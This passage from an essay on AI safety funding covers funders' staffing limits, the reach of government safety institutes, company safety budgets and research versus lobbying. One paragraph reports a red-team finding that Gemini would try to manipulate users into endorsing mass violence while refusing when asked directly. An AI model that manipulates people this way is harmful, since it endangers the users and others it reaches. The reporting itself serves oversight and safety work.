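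Coefficient Giving has responded to its staff shortage by making bigger grants with fewer checks. It says a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for his institute, which will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. Speed helps if AI is advancing quickly, but it means fewer people check the judgment of a funder that already dominates the field.

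In the same September post, Coefficient said it was "hiring aggressively" and that staff time was the main thing holding it back. By mid-October its careers page listed no open jobs. It may have been between hiring rounds, but an outsider can't easily confirm how much a lack of staff time holds it back.

A shortage of money is also hard to separate from a shortage of people. Kratsios told the House hearing that the experts CAISSI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that attracting them for short "tours of duty" would take resources. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for bigger salary budgets for the same reason. But if every employer raises its offers, the same researchers move between employers at higher pay. Training adds new researchers, but with a delay. MATS, a program that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, received nearly $40 million from Coefficient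 last year and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

### What money can't buy

METR's fundraising succeeded, but Anthropic still made redactions, and METR's study of OpenAI's training was narrower than it had proposed. More donations would not have changed either outcome.

Some people see this as the main problem. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has said he knows of about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, that would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI. But he says he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite to adopt. Other researchers doubt the measures would be enough for systems far more capable than people. If Shlegeris is even partly right, a rule requiring companies to adopt some of the existing measures would do more good than grants to develop new ones.

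Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, wants Congress to use the powers it already has. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety test results. Hearings cost very little. He also speculates that the Chinese government may be stealing American models, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has. The US government's own access depends on the companies' consent.

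Wiblin doesn't think hearings and bigger budgets will be enough. He wants rules that slow development while AI is around human level. Supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto, and he doubts they have those votes yet.

The EU is the best test of whether legal authority is what AI safety oversight lacks, because its AI Office can now inspect models and fine companies. The office still needs money for the staff and methods to use those powers. Founders Pledge warns that without better testing, legal mandates will produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". CAISI has methods and some staff but cannot compel companies to cooperate.

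### Can company budgets keep up?

Some people expect companies to pay for safety because a company that trains a larger model also has more revenue and more reason to test it. Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation comes closest to making this case when he writes that AI companies put substantial resources into model safety. The best evidence for this view is the size of company budgets, since even 1% of Anthropic's research computing would cost more than the combined budgets of CAISI and UK AISI.

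Company money can also pay to fix problems that outsiders can only find. FAR.AI discovered that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A small nonprofit could not have retrained the model, but it showed Google the problem before Google acted.

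A growing company doesn't necessarily spend more on safety. If its computing budget triples while the safety share drops from 3% to 1%, safety research gets the same amount of computing as before, for a model that may be much more dangerous. Nobody outside the companies knows which way the share is moving. Zaremba doesn't claim that company spending is enough, and his foundation lists model safety among the things it funds. Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down also suggests that he doesn't think safety work is keeping pace.

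### What state funding doesn't guarantee

Founders Pledge is also skeptical of governments. Its researcher Sammy Martin writes that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions has weakened under the current government and that ministers could quickly dismantle what took years to build. Founders Pledge therefore gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to defend the institutions through polling and press work. UK AISI's planned budget is flat, so the warning is still only a forecast.

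The record elsewhere supports some of this doubt. NASA missed its asteroid deadline, the budget for the US medical stockpile has not kept up with what the stockpile should hold, and Kratsios said in July that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. But these failures are easy to see because a law or an official plan specifies what the program should have done. A public program may underperform for years, but voters and legislators can measure how far behind it is. They can't do this for AI safety because nobody has set goals for it.

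### More funders, or different ones?

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called the field "profoundly underfunded". A year later Coefficient named staff time as its own main limit. The two statements are compatible, because the first was about the field and the second was about one funder. It also gave reasons for wanting other donors that have little to do with the total:

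- Good Ventures, its main source of money, declines some good projects, including certain conservative policy groups.
- Policy groups need funders who suit their politics. A right-of-center group is more credible with right-of-center donors, and a European one with European donors.
- Other funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes. It admits that it was slow to expand technical safety research, and that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some.

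Many grantees also refuse to depend on one donor, which helps explain how money can sit unspent while good organizations lack funds. Suppose a laboratory needs $10 million but will take no more than half of its income from Good Ventures. If other donors give $3 million, Good Ventures can give only $3 million, however much it has, and the laboratory gets $6 million. If another donor gives $1 million more, Good Ventures can add $1 million too, and the total rises to $8 million.

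Coefficient says that, for reasons like these, the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This is Coefficient's claim about its own recommendations, not a measurement. It offers to help donors choose projects, and was already advising more than 20 donors to AI safety when it wrote the article. If they follow its advice, grantees will have more funders, but much the same people will have chosen the projects.

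### Research or advocacy?

Other critics think the field needs to pay for different work. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 essay, claims that the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest safety group that can lobby freely spent $310,000. The essay argues that companies can ignore safety research unless a law requires them to use it.

US tax law, however, favours gifts to charities over gifts to lobbying groups. Gifts to ordinary charities are tax-deductible, but charities face strict limits on lobbying. Groups known as 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code, can lobby without limit, but gifts to them earn no deduction. According to the essay, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity saves $341,250 in federal tax. For the same personal cost, the donor could give a lobbying group $658,750.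 The figures differ for gifts of shares, which can also avoid capital gains tax, and much of the money expected from Anthropic's staff will be in shares.

The gap in lobbying is smaller than the two figures suggest. Industry lobbying on AI also covers issues such as chip exports and government contracts, and one of the groups the essay recommends started with $20 million from Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that Coefficient had made more policy grants than the essay counted. They also said that charities which campaign publicly on AI risk are short of money too, so whether a group does research or advocacy matters more than its tax status. They did not rebut the essay's central point that large funders prefer research.

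Advocacy is the only use of donations that could lead to new legal authority, so the critics' argument is strongest if Shlegeris and Wiblin are right about what is missing. But here too, the shortage may be of people. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that when Anthropic wanted to pay for political work, only a few established groups had credible political operatives in charge. He thinks the safety movement has therefore committed too much to a single political bet, and that the biggest networks keep gaining influence. Donors who switch from research to those few groups would add to that bet, and donors who want to back a different one may first have to find somebody to run it.
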